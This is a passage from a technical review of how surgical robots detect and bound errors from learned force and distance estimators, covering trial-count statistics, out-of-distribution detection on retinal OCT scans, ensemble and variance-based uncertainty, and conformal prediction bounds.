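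Frames from one approach are similar but not identical, so each approach may count as slightly more than one trial. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same approach. With *m* = 300 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 frames count as about 20 independent trials, which lowers the bound only to 14%.

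The results of different approaches can depend on one another too. If failures come mainly from unusual stiffness, 100 approaches to the same liver add little to the first few, so the strength of the test depends mainly on the number of livers. Jungo and colleagues had recordings from four pig eyes. A limit that worked without failure on all four could still fail on as many as 53% of eyes, even if the test included many thousands of OCT lines.

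Reinke and colleagues, who drew on a panel of 92 experts, advise researchers to state which level of the data is independent, combine results within each video or patient, and avoid confidence intervals based on frames. Their experiments on surgical videos showed that ignoring how frames are grouped can make results look more certain than they are and change which algorithm ranks best.

When there are some failures, the tester can calculate an interval by resampling whole patients, a method called a cluster bootstrap. *Multi-class classification of central and non-central geographic atrophy using optical coherence tomography* used it for software that classifies a retinal disease. The researchers drew patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, kept each patient's visits together, and recalculated the scores 2,000 times. The spread of the scores measures how much the result depends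 on which patients happened to be in the test. But if no patient had a failure, every resample also has none, and the interval is again zero to zero. The tester then has to go back to the rule of three, with *n* as the number of patients.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

The rule of three also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim of a low miss rate. The times below assume one trial a minute, day and night.

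| Miss rate to rule out | Independent trials without a miss | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 5.7 years |

A robot could perhaps make 30,000 approaches to silicone in three weeks. But if the tissue is the main source of failures, the trials need to use different livers, and a robot could not test 30,000 of those. A single miss also increases the number of trials needed to support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, from 3,000 to about 4,700.

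If the developer retrains the network to correct that miss, the old trials no longer measure how often it fails, because it is now a different estimator. The developer also can't reuse the failed cases as an unbiased test, since the network has been trained on them.

Simulation can supply millions of trials cheaply, but these put an upper bound on the failure rate only for conditions the simulation reproduces correctly. Tests on real tissue are similarly limited. Three thousand successful approaches to healthy bowel provide little evidence about scarred bowel, and no calculation from those trials can correct for a condition the tester left out.

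How often patients are harmed depends on how often dangerous approaches occur, as well as on the share of them that the limit misses. If one operation in ten includes a dangerous approach and the limit misses 1% of those, a miss occurs about once in 1,000 operations. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe the injury would be and on the failure rates that safety standards allow.

A designer who needs a much lower miss rate could add a second safeguard. Two safeguards that each miss 1% of dangerous approaches would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. For each safeguard, 300 trials without a miss could support the 1% figure. Two networks trained on the same recordings would probably not fail independently, because the same unfamiliar tissue could cause errors in both.

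## Detecting unfamiliar inputs before the estimate is used

During an operation, the true force or distance is unknown, so the robot can't measure how wrong an estimate is. But it can check whether the input resembles the estimator's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unusual each input is and rejects those that score above a threshold. The robot doesn't use estimates from rejected inputs, and a later section covers what it should do instead.

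Researchers have tested several such detectors for a robot-held needle with an OCT probe. A network estimates the distance to the retina from the probe's lines of depth data, which blood, another instrument or a defect in the optical fibre can spoil.

### Scoring a scan

Jungo and colleagues used a detector called MahaAD, which is trained only on normal scans, so nobody has to list the possible disturbances in advance. The software groups ten consecutive lines into a small image called an M-scan and passes it through EfficientNet-B0, a network already trained on everyday photographs. The network processes the image in nine blocks, each of which produces a set of features. The software then averages each feature over the whole image to get a list of numbers, *f*ₖ, for each block *k*.

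The researchers did this for a collection of normal scans. For each block, they calculated the mean of the lists, μₖ, and their covariance matrix, Σₖ, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The mean and covariance define a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. For a new scan, the software calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of each Gaussian and adds up the nine distances:

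*d*ₖ = √( (*f*ₖ − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (*f*ₖ − μₖ) )

*s* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₉

If *s* is greater than a threshold τ, the detector rejects all ten lines.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a scan is from the average in units of normal variation. As a small example, suppose a block had only two features, brightness and sharpness, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that bright scans are usually sharp, with a correlation of 0.8. For a scan with brightness *a* and sharpness *b*, the formula becomes

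*d*² = (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36

A scan that is brighter and sharper than average, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, has *d*² = 1.6/0.36 = 4.4, so *d* is about 2.1. A bright but blurred scan, with *a* = 2 and *b* = −2, has *d*² = 14.4/0.36 = 40, so *d* is about 6.3. With a threshold of 3, the detector accepts the sharp scan and rejects the blurred one. Checking each feature separately couldn't distinguish the two scans, because each feature is two standard deviations from its average in both.

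A real block can have hundreds of features. For 300 features, the covariance matrix has about 45,000 different entries. Jungo and colleagues fitted their detector to 334 M-scans, which are only enough for a rough estimate of such a matrix. More scans would probably help, and they would be easy to add because the detector can be fitted without knowing the distance in each scan.

### Results on pig eyes

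Jungo and colleagues recorded about 900,000 lines from each of four pig eyes. They used three eyes for training and the fourth for evaluation. For the detector, they picked 334 scans in which they could identify the retina, all from the training eyes.

Their first experiment used 2,000 M-scans with known distances. The researchers varied the share of corrupted scans from 0 to 90% and used eight kinds of corruption: noise, blurring, contrast changes, brightness changes, blank stripes, a blank rectangle, depth shifts and zooming. Each detector rejected some scans, and the researchers measured the average distance error on the rest.

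With MahaAD, this error stayed almost constant however many scans were corrupted. The only alternative that matched it was a classifier trained to recognise corrupted scans. But that classifier had been trained on four of the eight types of corruption, and MahaAD was better at detecting the other four, especially zooming and blank rectangles.

The other four detectors did worse than using every scan. One used the entropy of the distance network's output, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many depths. Another used the signal-to-noise ratio. A third applied the Mahalanobis distance to the raw scans instead of to a network's features, and the last used Glow, a model that estimates how probable a scan is.

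It may seem odd that rejecting scans could be worse than keeping them all. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 scans are corrupted and a detector rejects 400. If it picks them at random, about 320 of the remaining 1,600 are corrupted, which is the same 20% as before. If it rejects only good scans, the corrupted share rises to 25%. An entropy score that does worse than no rejection is therefore worse than picking scans at random. The distance network must have been confident on many of the scans where it was badly wrong, perhaps because the edge of a blank rectangle looks like a crisp surface. (The next section covers other ways to estimate a network's uncertainty, such as ensembles.)

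In this experiment, each detector rejected exactly as many scans as the researchers had corrupted. If they had corrupted 30%, it rejected the 30% with the highest scores. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but in surgery nobody knows how many scans are bad, so a detector needs a fixed threshold, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also could not measure how often a detector would reject scans when nothing was wrong, because the detectors rejected none when no scans were corrupted.

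The second experiment used the 258 real M-scans in which nobody could label the retina's position, along with 258 normal ones. MahaAD again separated the two groups best, and the classifier trained on known corruptions did significantly worse. The signal-to-noise ratio did better than in the first experiment, but the researchers suspect this was because of how they selected the scans. Glow and the raw-scan version tended to rate the unusual scans as more normal than the normal ones. This is a known weakness of detectors like Glow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that a model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

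This experiment did not test a fixed threshold either, since the researchers scored how well each detector ranked the scans. It also left out a dangerous kind of scan, in which the retina seems to be visible at the wrong depth. Such a scan would be harder to detect than one in which a person can't find the retina at all, which probably looks quite abnormal. Some of the unusual scans that MahaAD missed did contain retina-like structures.

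### Eight wrong decisions a second

*Robust distance estimation with out-of-distribution detection in ophthalmic surgery* (Briel, Haide and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer system on human eyes outside the body. The system combines a model of the retina's shape with an analysis of how the measurements change over time, and it tries to correct bad distances as well as detect them. It identified out-of-distribution measurements with 88.8% accuracy, and its average distance error was below 40 µm in tests that included blood and obstructions.

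An accuracy of 88.8% means that 11.2% of the decisions were wrong. The probe in the pig-eye study recorded 700 lines a second in groups of ten, or 70 M-scans a second. At that rate, the system would make about eight wrong decisions every second.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose that 1% of scans are bad and that the system is right 88.8% of the time on both good and bad scans. Of the 7,000 scans taken in 100 seconds, 70 would be bad. The system would reject 62 of these and accept eight, but it would also reject about 776 good scans. More than nine in ten rejections would be false, so the robot couldn't stop for every rejection.

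A single undetected bad scan does little harm, because it lasts about 14 milliseconds and a needle moving at 2 mm/s travels only 0.03 mm in that time. But errors are likely to affect several scans in a row, because whatever spoils one scan usually spoils the next. If the needle should stop 0.4 mm from the retina and the system accepts bad distances for 0.2 s, a needle moving at this speed can reach the retina.

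The average error of 40 µm doesn't rule out occasional large errors. If 1% of the distances were wrong by 2 mm, they would add only 20 µm to the average.

### Checking the distance instead of the scan

A detector can also check the distance after the network has estimated it. *Intraoperative fusion of models and data for robust distance sensing* (Briel, Haide and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that first scans the unobstructed retina and builds a map of its surface. During the procedure, the software calculates the expected distance from the map and the instrument's position. If the network's estimate differs by more than 0.6 mm, the software rejects it and uses the map's distance instead. Outside the mapped area, the software uses a rough spherical model of the eye, so the threshold there is 1.2 mm.

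The researchers tested this check on two human cadaver eyes. In one, a surgeon repeatedly put a light pipe, a fibre that lights the inside of the eye, between the probe and the retina. In the other, the eye's detached lens lay on the retina. They counted a reading as wrong if it was more than 0.3 mm from the distance they had recorded on the same path without obstructions.

| Test | Wrong readings accepted | Correct readings rejected | Accuracy |
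|---|---|---|---|
| Light pipe, map from a quick spiral scan | 75 of 527 (14%) | 53 of 792 (7%) | 90.3% |
| Light pipe, map from a dense grid scan | 52 of 527 (10%) | 0 of 792 | 96.1% |
| Detached lens, map from a quick spiral scan | 106 of 334 (32%) | 208 of 986 (21%) | 76.2% |

The check worked best with the dense map, which took too long to record for use in a clinic. It did worst in the lens test, where much of the instrument's path lay outside the map and the spherical model was wrong by an average of 1.3 mm. In the first test, the check let through 62% of the network's estimates. This share, called the coverage, was close to the 60% of estimates that were correct. But 75 of the estimates let through were wrong, so a designer shouldn't judge a detector by its coverage alone.

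The check accepts some errors because of the threshold itself. Even with a perfect map, it would accept any error between 0.3 and 0.6 mm. Briel and colleagues designed the system for laser treatment at 2 to 3 mm from the retina, with a tolerance of about 0.5 mm either way. Working closer to the retina leaves less room for error. In *A Shared Control Architecture for Vitreoretinal Surgery with Safety Guarantee*, Piccinelli, Vesentini and colleagues kept an instrument between 0.8 and 1.2 mm from the retina of a pig's eye. An over-reading of 0.5 mm would pass a 0.6 mm check, but an instrument that appeared to be 1 mm from the retina would then be only 0.5 mm away, well outside this band.

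Piccinelli and colleagues' controller uses a smoothed map of the retina rather than each new reading, so a few bad readings during mapping have little effect. But a whole patch of bad readings could shift the band, and could also mislead any check that compares new readings with a map made by the same network.

Checking the distance has an advantage over scoring the scan because the difference from the expected distance has a sign. An obstruction in front of the retina usually makes the distance read too short, which would only stop the needle early. A designer could therefore set a tighter threshold for readings longer than expected than for shorter ones. MahaAD's score has no sign, so it can't distinguish dangerous errors from safe ones.

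### Reconstruction and forecasting

Many detectors for other robots work on time series, such as force and position signals, instead of images. A common type uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. If it is trained only on normal signals, it should reconstruct normal signals well and unusual ones badly.

Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, tested autoencoders on industrial robots that inserted plugs, drove screws and polished metal. The software took 100 consecutive readings at a time, recorded at 500 a second. For each signal *i*, such as one direction of force, it calculated the average difference between the readings *x* and their reconstructions *x′*:

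*L*ᵢ = (1/100) Σ |*x*(*i*) − *x′*(*i*)|

The threshold for each signal was the largest value of *L*ᵢ in normal runs that the researchers had not used for training.

The researchers measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It exceeded 0.96 for plugs and screws, where the faults included misaligned parts and blocked holes. In polishing, the detectors reliably found severe faults but not subtle ones, such as the wrong grade of sandpaper or parts displaced by less than 3 cm.

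This approach may be harder to use in surgery. Grambow and colleagues note that robots on fixed paths produce very similar signals in each run, whereas more flexible control adds variation. A surgeon steering by hand adds even more, so normal scores would spread out and the threshold would have to rise. The averaging also delays detection, because a fault may have to fill much of the 0.2-second window before *L*ᵢ passes the threshold. In the earlier example of a tool pressing on tissue, the force rises by 2 N in that time.

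A forecasting detector predicts the next readings from the previous ones and compares them with what the sensor records. This can detect faults that are invisible in a single scan. If the probe's signal freezes, MahaAD still classifies every M-scan as normal, but a forecast that includes the robot's movement would predict a change in distance. Jungo and colleagues' system largely ignores the order of the scans, which they consider a limitation, and they plan to add a filter that tracks the distance over time.

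Comparing readings with a forecast can miss an error that grows slowly, because the previous readings already contain most of the error and so each new one is close to the forecast. It can also reject a correct reading when the patient moves suddenly, which is when an accurate reading matters most. Reconstruction avoids this second problem if the training data include such movements, but it can miss simple faults, because an autoencoder may restore a flat or blank signal quite accurately without ever having seen one.

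### Familiar inputs with wrong estimates, and the reverse

All the detectors that use only the input have a more basic limitation, because they measure how unusual the input is rather than how wrong the estimate will be.

An input can look normal while its relation to the true quantity has changed. The optical probe measures how long light takes to return, and light travels about 1.34 times more slowly in the eye's fluid than in air. If someone leaves the software calibrated for air, a retina 0.40 mm away in fluid will appear to be 0.54 mm away. The scan looks ordinary and the retina appears at a depth that is common in the training data, so nothing in the scan would cause the detector to reject it. Force estimators have the same problem with tissue that is stiffer than it looks, as with the identical-looking silicone samples. Changing the detector's threshold can't fix this, because the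 input doesn't contain the information needed to detect the error.

The check against a map of the retina might not help with the calibration error either. If the robot made the map with the same wrong setting, both distances would be too long by the same factor.

An estimate can also be good enough when the input is unfamiliar. Some of the normal scans that MahaAD rejected had an unusually bright layer beneath the retina's inner surface, but the retina was still identifiable. A larger change, such as from simulated scans to real ones, can be harmless too. *Intraoperative 3D reconstruction and geometric modeling using sensorized microsurgical instruments* (Briel, Haide and colleagues) reports that a distance network trained on simulated scans had an average error of 14 µm on cadaver eyes, against 7 µm for one trained on cadaver eyes. A detector fitted to the simulated scans might well have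 rejected many of the real ones, but an average error of 14 µm hardly matters for a limit set at 0.4 mm.

The designer should test a detector against errors in the estimate as well as against scans that people have labelled as unusual. A detector that rejects every odd-looking scan but accepts a few whose estimates are far too high may score well in the usual comparison with those labels and still leave the patient at risk.

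### Setting the threshold from tolerated false stops

A designer can start from the number of false stops that surgeons would accept. Suppose they would accept one in every ten normal operations, and the needle spends ten minutes near the retina in each. At 70 M-scans a second, the detector makes 42,000 decisions per operation. If every rejection stopped the robot and the scans were independent, the detector could reject only about one normal scan in 400,000.

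A threshold equal to the highest score among 334 normal scans would reject far too many normal scans. A new normal scan has about a 1 in 335 chance of exceeding that score, which means around 125 rejections per operation. The number would be higher if the designer set the threshold using the same scans that defined the averages, because new scans tend to lie further from those averages.

The designer also cannot rely on the theoretical Gaussian distribution to predict the number of false stops. In the example with two features, 1.1% of normal scans would lie beyond a distance of 3 if the features were exactly Gaussian. Real features are only roughly Gaussian, and the theory is least reliable for the rare, extreme scores that cause false stops.

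It is more practical to stop only after several rejections in a row, and to set the threshold from recordings of whole operations. With five rejections, the procedure would be as follows:

- Record normal operations that the detector's fitting data do not include.
- In each operation, find the lowest score in every run of five consecutive scans. The highest of these values is the lowest threshold that would have let the operation finish without a stop.
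- With nine operations, set the threshold to the largest of the nine values.

If the next operation is comparable to these nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest value, so the detector has a 1 in 10 chance of interrupting the new one. To reduce that chance to 1 in 100, the designer needs 99 operations. The method works even though neighbouring scans resemble each other, because it counts operations and not scans. But the recordings should cover the range of patients, surgeons and probes that the robot will encounter, and nine are very unlikely to do that.

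Waiting for five rejections takes about 0.07 s. At 2 mm/s, the needle moves 0.14 mm in that time, so the designer has to add that distance to the trip distance.

This threshold limits false stops but not the errors that the detector accepts. To measure those errors, the designer keeps the threshold fixed and tests the system on disturbed scans with known distances. The trip distance has to allow for the largest over-reading that the detector accepts. If the detector accepts an over-reading of 0.5 mm, the needle has to stop 0.5 mm further from the retina than it would with a perfect estimate, which may make an injection impossible. Lowering the threshold might catch that error, but with more false stops. If no threshold keeps both the accepted errors and the false stops within acceptable limits, the designer needs a better detector or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the scan.

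## Using the estimator's own uncertainty to warn and stop

A learned sensor can also estimate how wrong its output may be, and the robot can warn or stop when this predictive uncertainty is high. The uncertainty is in newtons or millimetres, so it is easier to relate to a safety limit than a detector's score. But the estimate and its uncertainty usually depend on the same training data, so an unfamiliar input can make both unreliable. In the retinal experiment, for instance, rejecting scans based on the entropy of the network's output gave worse results than keeping them all.

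### Noise and ignorance

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the signal, and collecting more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training examples and shrinks as the designer adds them.

A force estimator trained on healthy heart muscle might receive a sharp image of scarred muscle. The image has little noise, but the training data included no examples linking such images to the correct force. Kendall and Gal warn that a measure of noise alone cannot identify inputs outside the training data, which are the ones a safety limit most needs to catch.

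### A variance output

The cheapest way to obtain an uncertainty is to give the network a second output. For each input it then returns an estimate μ and a variance σ², and training minimises a loss based on the Gaussian distribution:

*L* = ½ log σ² + (*y* − μ)² / (2σ²)

Here *y* is the true value and σ is the predicted standard deviation, in newtons for a force estimator. The loss penalises an error more heavily when σ is small, but it also penalises a large σ. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 0.8 N. The loss is 29.7 if σ is 0.1 N and 1.6 if σ is 5 N. It is lowest, at about 0.3, when σ is also 0.8 N. Over many examples, σ² therefore settles near the average squared error for similar inputs. Training needs only the true forces, not labels for the uncertainty.

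The loss does not determine σ for inputs unlike the training data. If the outputs drift towards the constants that Kang and colleagues describe, σ rises to the spread of all the training forces, which would often be large enough to trigger a warning. But if the tissue looks familiar and is stiffer than the training tissue, as with the identical-looking silicone samples, σ stays low even though the force estimate is wrong.

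### Ensembles and dropout

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same data. The networks start from different random weights and receive the examples in different orders. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but their answers to unfamiliar inputs may differ. The ensemble's estimate is the average of the networks' estimates, and its variance has two parts:

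combined σ² = average of the networks' σ² + variance of their estimates

Suppose each of five networks returns a σ of 0.2 N. On familiar tissue they estimate 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 N, and the combined σ is 0.24 N. On unfamiliar tissue they estimate 1.0, 1.7, 2.2, 3.5 and 4.1 N, and the combined σ is 1.16 N.

If all five networks drift to the average training force of 1.2 N, though, their predictions match, and only their variance outputs can still give a warning. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a related weakness when they fitted a simple curve to 20 points, where the disagreement between ordinary networks was a worse measure of uncertainty than the combined output of networks that also predicted variance.

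Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) analysed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, needs only one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time. The spread of the answers serves as the uncertainty estimate, as the disagreement between networks does in an ensemble.

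Ensembles generally do better than dropout. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) cites the explanation that separately trained networks are less alike than repeated runs of one network. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares the two methods on robots that handle soft tissue.

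### A force sensor that loses channels

In *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing*, Sun, Dong and colleagues use a variance output to decide when a damaged catheter sensor is still safe to rely on. The sensor has four optical fibres around a thin tube, each with two gratings, and provides 100 readings a second. Each grating is one channel, so a broken fibre removes two of the eight channels.

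Along with the signals, the network receives a mask that marks each channel as working or missing, and it ignores the missing ones. During training, the researchers ran each batch twice, once with all channels and once with up to seven hidden at random. The estimates were worse with channels hidden, so the Gaussian loss pushed σ up in those cases. Sun and colleagues describe the result as a practical substitute for a measure of the model's ignorance. It works as a substitute for the kind of missing information they simulated, but there is no reason to expect it to work for other kinds.

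The researchers calibrated the sensor by pressing on it with a robot arm and comparing its readings with those of a commercial force sensor. The root-mean-square error was 0.0066 N with all channels working and 0.0126 N with four lost, averaged over all 70 sets of four. The same design trained without hiding any channels had an error of about 0.13 N with four lost. Using 255 separate networks, one for each combination of working channels, gave an error of 0.0154 N.

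Some combinations were much worse than the average of 0.0126 N. In the five worst, all of which included the loss of one particular fibre, the error was about 0.07 N. In the catheter ablation example, where the window between too little and too much force is less than 0.3 N, an error of that size would take up a quarter of the window. Only six of the 70 combinations can result from exactly two broken fibres, so the average is a rather poor guide to the error from the most obvious way to lose four channels.

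Across the sets of four lost channels, the predicted uncertainty σ had a correlation of 0.94 with a measure of how poorly the remaining channels determine the force.

Sun and colleagues also compared their variance output with a five-network ensemble and with 30 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. With four channels lost, the rank correlation between σ and the actual error was 0.68 for the variance output and 0.63 for both alternatives. With all channels working, the three methods were almost equal, at 0.56 to 0.58. The main advantage of the variance output is speed, since it needs one network run instead of five or 30.

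### Warning at 0.022 N and stopping at 0.044 N

The robot's response depends on the largest σ among the three force axes. The robot continues normally while this value is below 0.022 N, enters a degraded state with a warning from 0.022 N, and stops at 0.044 N.

With four channels lost, 69% of the test estimates had a σ below a threshold of 0.022 N, and 98.5% of those were within 0.02 N of the true force. Raising the threshold to 0.044 N let more estimates pass (82%), but a smaller share of them (92.3%) were within 0.02 N.

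The 92.3% overstates the accuracy of the warning range because it includes all the good estimates below 0.022 N. Subtracting those gives the figure for the warning range alone. The paper also reports that about 88% of estimates are within 0.02 N when every estimate passes, which allows a rough calculation of the same share for the estimates that trigger a stop.

| Predicted uncertainty | Robot's response | Share of estimates | Within 0.02 N of the true force |
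|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.022 N | Continues | 69% | 98.5% |
| 0.022 to 0.044 N | Warns | 13% | About 59% (calculated) |
| 0.044 N or more | Stops | 18% | About two thirds (calculated) |

In the warning range, about four estimates in ten are wrong by more than 0.02 N, so a robot that keeps using them needs a larger allowance for error. Roughly two thirds of the estimates that trigger a stop are accurate enough to use. Oddly, these appear slightly more accurate than the estimates in the warning range, but the 88% figure is only approximate.

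These percentages don't distinguish readings that are too high from those that are too low, so they don't show how often the sensor made a dangerous error. Sun and colleagues also say the thresholds need recalibrating for each sensor, and they have not yet tested how well one sensor's thresholds work on another.

### Broken fibres in a live pig

In the test in a live pig, the researchers implanted a hard artificial tumour in the liver and moved the sensor across it automatically. The intact sensor registered a clear peak in force over the tumour. They then deliberately broke fibres at the connector, so the sensor lost two, four and finally six channels.

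With two channels lost, the force signal stayed stable and σ rose only slightly. With four lost, the force estimates swung widely and σ passed the warning threshold. With six lost, σ passed the stop threshold.

The rule therefore responded to real damage, including the noise and signal shifts that a simulated loss leaves out. But the paper reports no force errors for the pig, so the test can't show whether σ matched the size of the error. A simpler rule that warned when four channels were missing and stopped when six were would have acted at the same points. The variance output could do better than a count when losing one set of four channels is much worse than losing another, but the pig test did not compare such sets.

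### Faults that the mask doesn't show

Some faults don't appear in the mask. A cracked fibre might still return light, but with the wrong shift. Warming shifts the light a grating reflects, much as strain does, so temperature drift can look like force.

Sun and colleagues tested something similar in simulation. With four channels lost, they added either the same offset or random noise to the signals. The error rose from 0.0126 N to 0.031 N with the offset and 0.036 N with the noise. The stop rule depends on σ rising too, but they don't report whether it did.

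The network also had no examples from which to learn either the estimate or σ at 2 N, because the training forces only went up to about 1 N along each axis. New tissue probably matters less for this sensor than for a camera, because the fibres measure the bending of the sensor itself. But tissue pressing on the side of the tube could bend it in a way the calibration didn't include.

Research on image-based estimators suggests that σ often stays too low in such cases. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested variance outputs, ensembles and other methods on eight main datasets, four of them medical. They adjusted each method on familiar data so that its intervals contained the true value 90% of the time.

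One of their tests resembles the problem of high forces. The networks learned to estimate the volume of the heart's left ventricle from ultrasound images taken at the end of a contraction, when the volume is small. The researchers then tested them on images taken just before a contraction, when it is larger. The intervals contained the true volume only 60 to 80% of the time, depending on the method. In another test, networks trained on images of 50 to 150 cells had to count the cells in images containing 1 to 200. Even the intervals from an ensemble with variance outputs contained the true count only 59% of the time.

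Discarding estimates with a high σ improved the results on the cell images only slightly. A detector based on unusual features worked much better there, but not on the heart images, where it rejected 29% of the images and raised the share of intervals containing the true volume only from 73% to 75%.

### An exoskeleton that switches itself off

In *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of seven networks to estimate the wearer's position in the walking cycle, using recordings of nine people walking and jogging on a treadmill. When the seven estimates differed too much, the exoskeleton stopped applying torque and let the ankle move freely.

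On laboratory recordings, the disagreement separated familiar from unfamiliar movements almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. On an outdoor course with three new users and the exoskeleton operating, the AUROC fell to 0.818. The system was right 71% of the time on the course's unusually shallow stairs, compared with 89% on a standard flight.

The system did even worse around changes of activity, recognising only 49% of the unfamiliar data within half a second of a switch between familiar and unfamiliar movements. This is probably partly because the filter that smooths the uncertainty adds a delay of about a quarter of a second. A surgical tool that slips from one tissue to another would cause a similarly abrupt change.

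The exoskeleton also stopped assisting during about 11% of ordinary walking on level ground. Tourk and colleagues cite earlier research in which users trusted a device less after it unexpectedly withheld assistance on 2 to 5% of steps.

### Bad readings that come in clusters

Suppose every reading from the fibre sensor has a σ below 0.022 N and 1.5% of the readings are wrong by more than 0.02 N. At 100 readings a second, that is 1.5 bad readings a second. If the errors are independent, most last only one reading, or 0.01 s. Three in a row would occur about once an hour, and a filter that takes the median of the last five readings would remove nearly all the errors.

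Real errors are more likely to come in runs, as with the retinal scans. Over an hour, 1.5% of the readings is 54 s, which could be 18 episodes of 3 s each. A short median filter can't remove an error that lasts 3 s. If the sensor reads far too low during an episode, a tool moving at 10 mm/s could travel 30 mm before the readings recover.

Errors can also cluster in a few operations. If they all occur in one operation out of 20, the sensor is wrong for 30% of that operation, although the average over all 20 is still 1.5%. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) studies how dependence over time affects the share of intervals that contain the true value. When the dependence is very strong, this share may no longer follow a bell-shaped distribution, so the usual margins of error can be misleading.

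### A bound based on past errors

A variance output comes with no guarantee that σ is large enough. Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate a bound that holds with a chosen probability. It works with any estimator and any error distribution, but the past and future cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

Suppose a designer wants an upper bound on the true force that fails at most 1% of the time. The designer collects 199 calibration cases that were not part of the training data and calculates the residual for each, which is the true force minus the estimate. A positive residual means that the estimator read too low. If the next case is exchangeable with these, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the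 general rule for *N* calibration cases without ties:

*P*(new residual ≤ *k*-th smallest residual) = *k* / (*N* + 1)

For *N* = 199 and *k* = 198, the probability is 198/200, or 99%. The designer sorts the residuals and takes the 198th smallest. If it is 0.7 N, there is a 99% chance that the true force is at most the estimate plus 0.7 N. The designer can use this value as the allowance for under-reading in the trip-level formula. In the example where harm begins at 5 N and the force rises by 1 N before the robot stops, the trip level is 5 − 0.7 − 1 = 3.3 N.

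A 1% risk requires at least 99 calibration cases, and a 0.1% risk requires at least 999. With exactly that many, the bound uses the largest residual. With fewer, the method gives no finite bound.

The bound can also use σ. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain that the method works with any score, so the designer can divide each residual by its σ before sorting. If the 198th smallest ratio is 3, an estimate with a σ of 0.1 N gets an allowance of 0.3 N, and one with a σ of 0.5 N gets 1.5 N. The robot then stops earlier when the estimate is less certain. The 1% risk still holds if every σ is too small by the same factor, because the ratios grow by that factor.

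The 1% failure rate is an average, though. With 199 independent cases, about one calibration set in 20 gives a bound that fails more than 2.4% of the time. The failures may also be concentrated in the cases where they do the most harm. If 5% of cases involve high forces and all the failures are among them, the bound fails in 20% of high-force cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that no such method can guarantee the chosen rate for each input if the distribution is continuous and otherwise unknown. A designer can at least calibrate on cases where the true force was near the harmful level, so that the 1% rate applies to those cases.

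### New patients and devices

A new patient may have stiffer tissue than any in the calibration data, and a new instrument may have more friction. The next residual is then more likely to be among the largest, so it is not exchangeable with the earlier ones, and the real risk can be far above 1%. Gustafsson and colleagues included conformal intervals in their tests, and these also failed much more often than intended on unfamiliar data.

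Even if the new patient resembles the earlier ones, 199 residuals from ten patients are not enough to limit the risk to 1%. The designer has to count operations rather than residuals, as with the detector threshold in the previous section, for example by taking the largest under-reading from each of 199 patients. The bound then holds throughout the next patient's operation with 99% probability.

Surgical datasets are much smaller than this. In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) predicted the direction and length of an instrument's next movement in videos of pituitary surgery. They used six patients for calibration and four for testing, and repeated the experiment 20 times with different splits. The standard intervals were meant to contain the true length 70% of the time. They did so 67.9% of the time on average, but with a standard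 deviation of 12.9 percentage points between splits. The intervals for direction were more consistent, but they were about 112 degrees wide.

Sangalli and colleagues also found that separate intervals for direction and length contained both true values only 44% of the time, again with a target of 70% for each. A three-axis force sensor has the same problem. If each axis has its own bound with a 1% risk of failure, at least one bound could fail up to 3% of the time. The designer can keep the total risk to 1% by allowing each bound a third of that, but this raises the minimum number of calibration cases from 99 to 299.

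Weighted conformal methods can correct for some differences between the calibration data and new patients. If 10% of the calibration cases involved scarred tissue but 50% of future ones will, the designer can give each scarred case five times its original weight and reduce the weight of the others. As Barber and Pananjady point out, the designer must know how the conditions have changed. Weighting also can't correct for a type of tissue missing from the calibration data, because there are no measured errors for that tissue to reweight.

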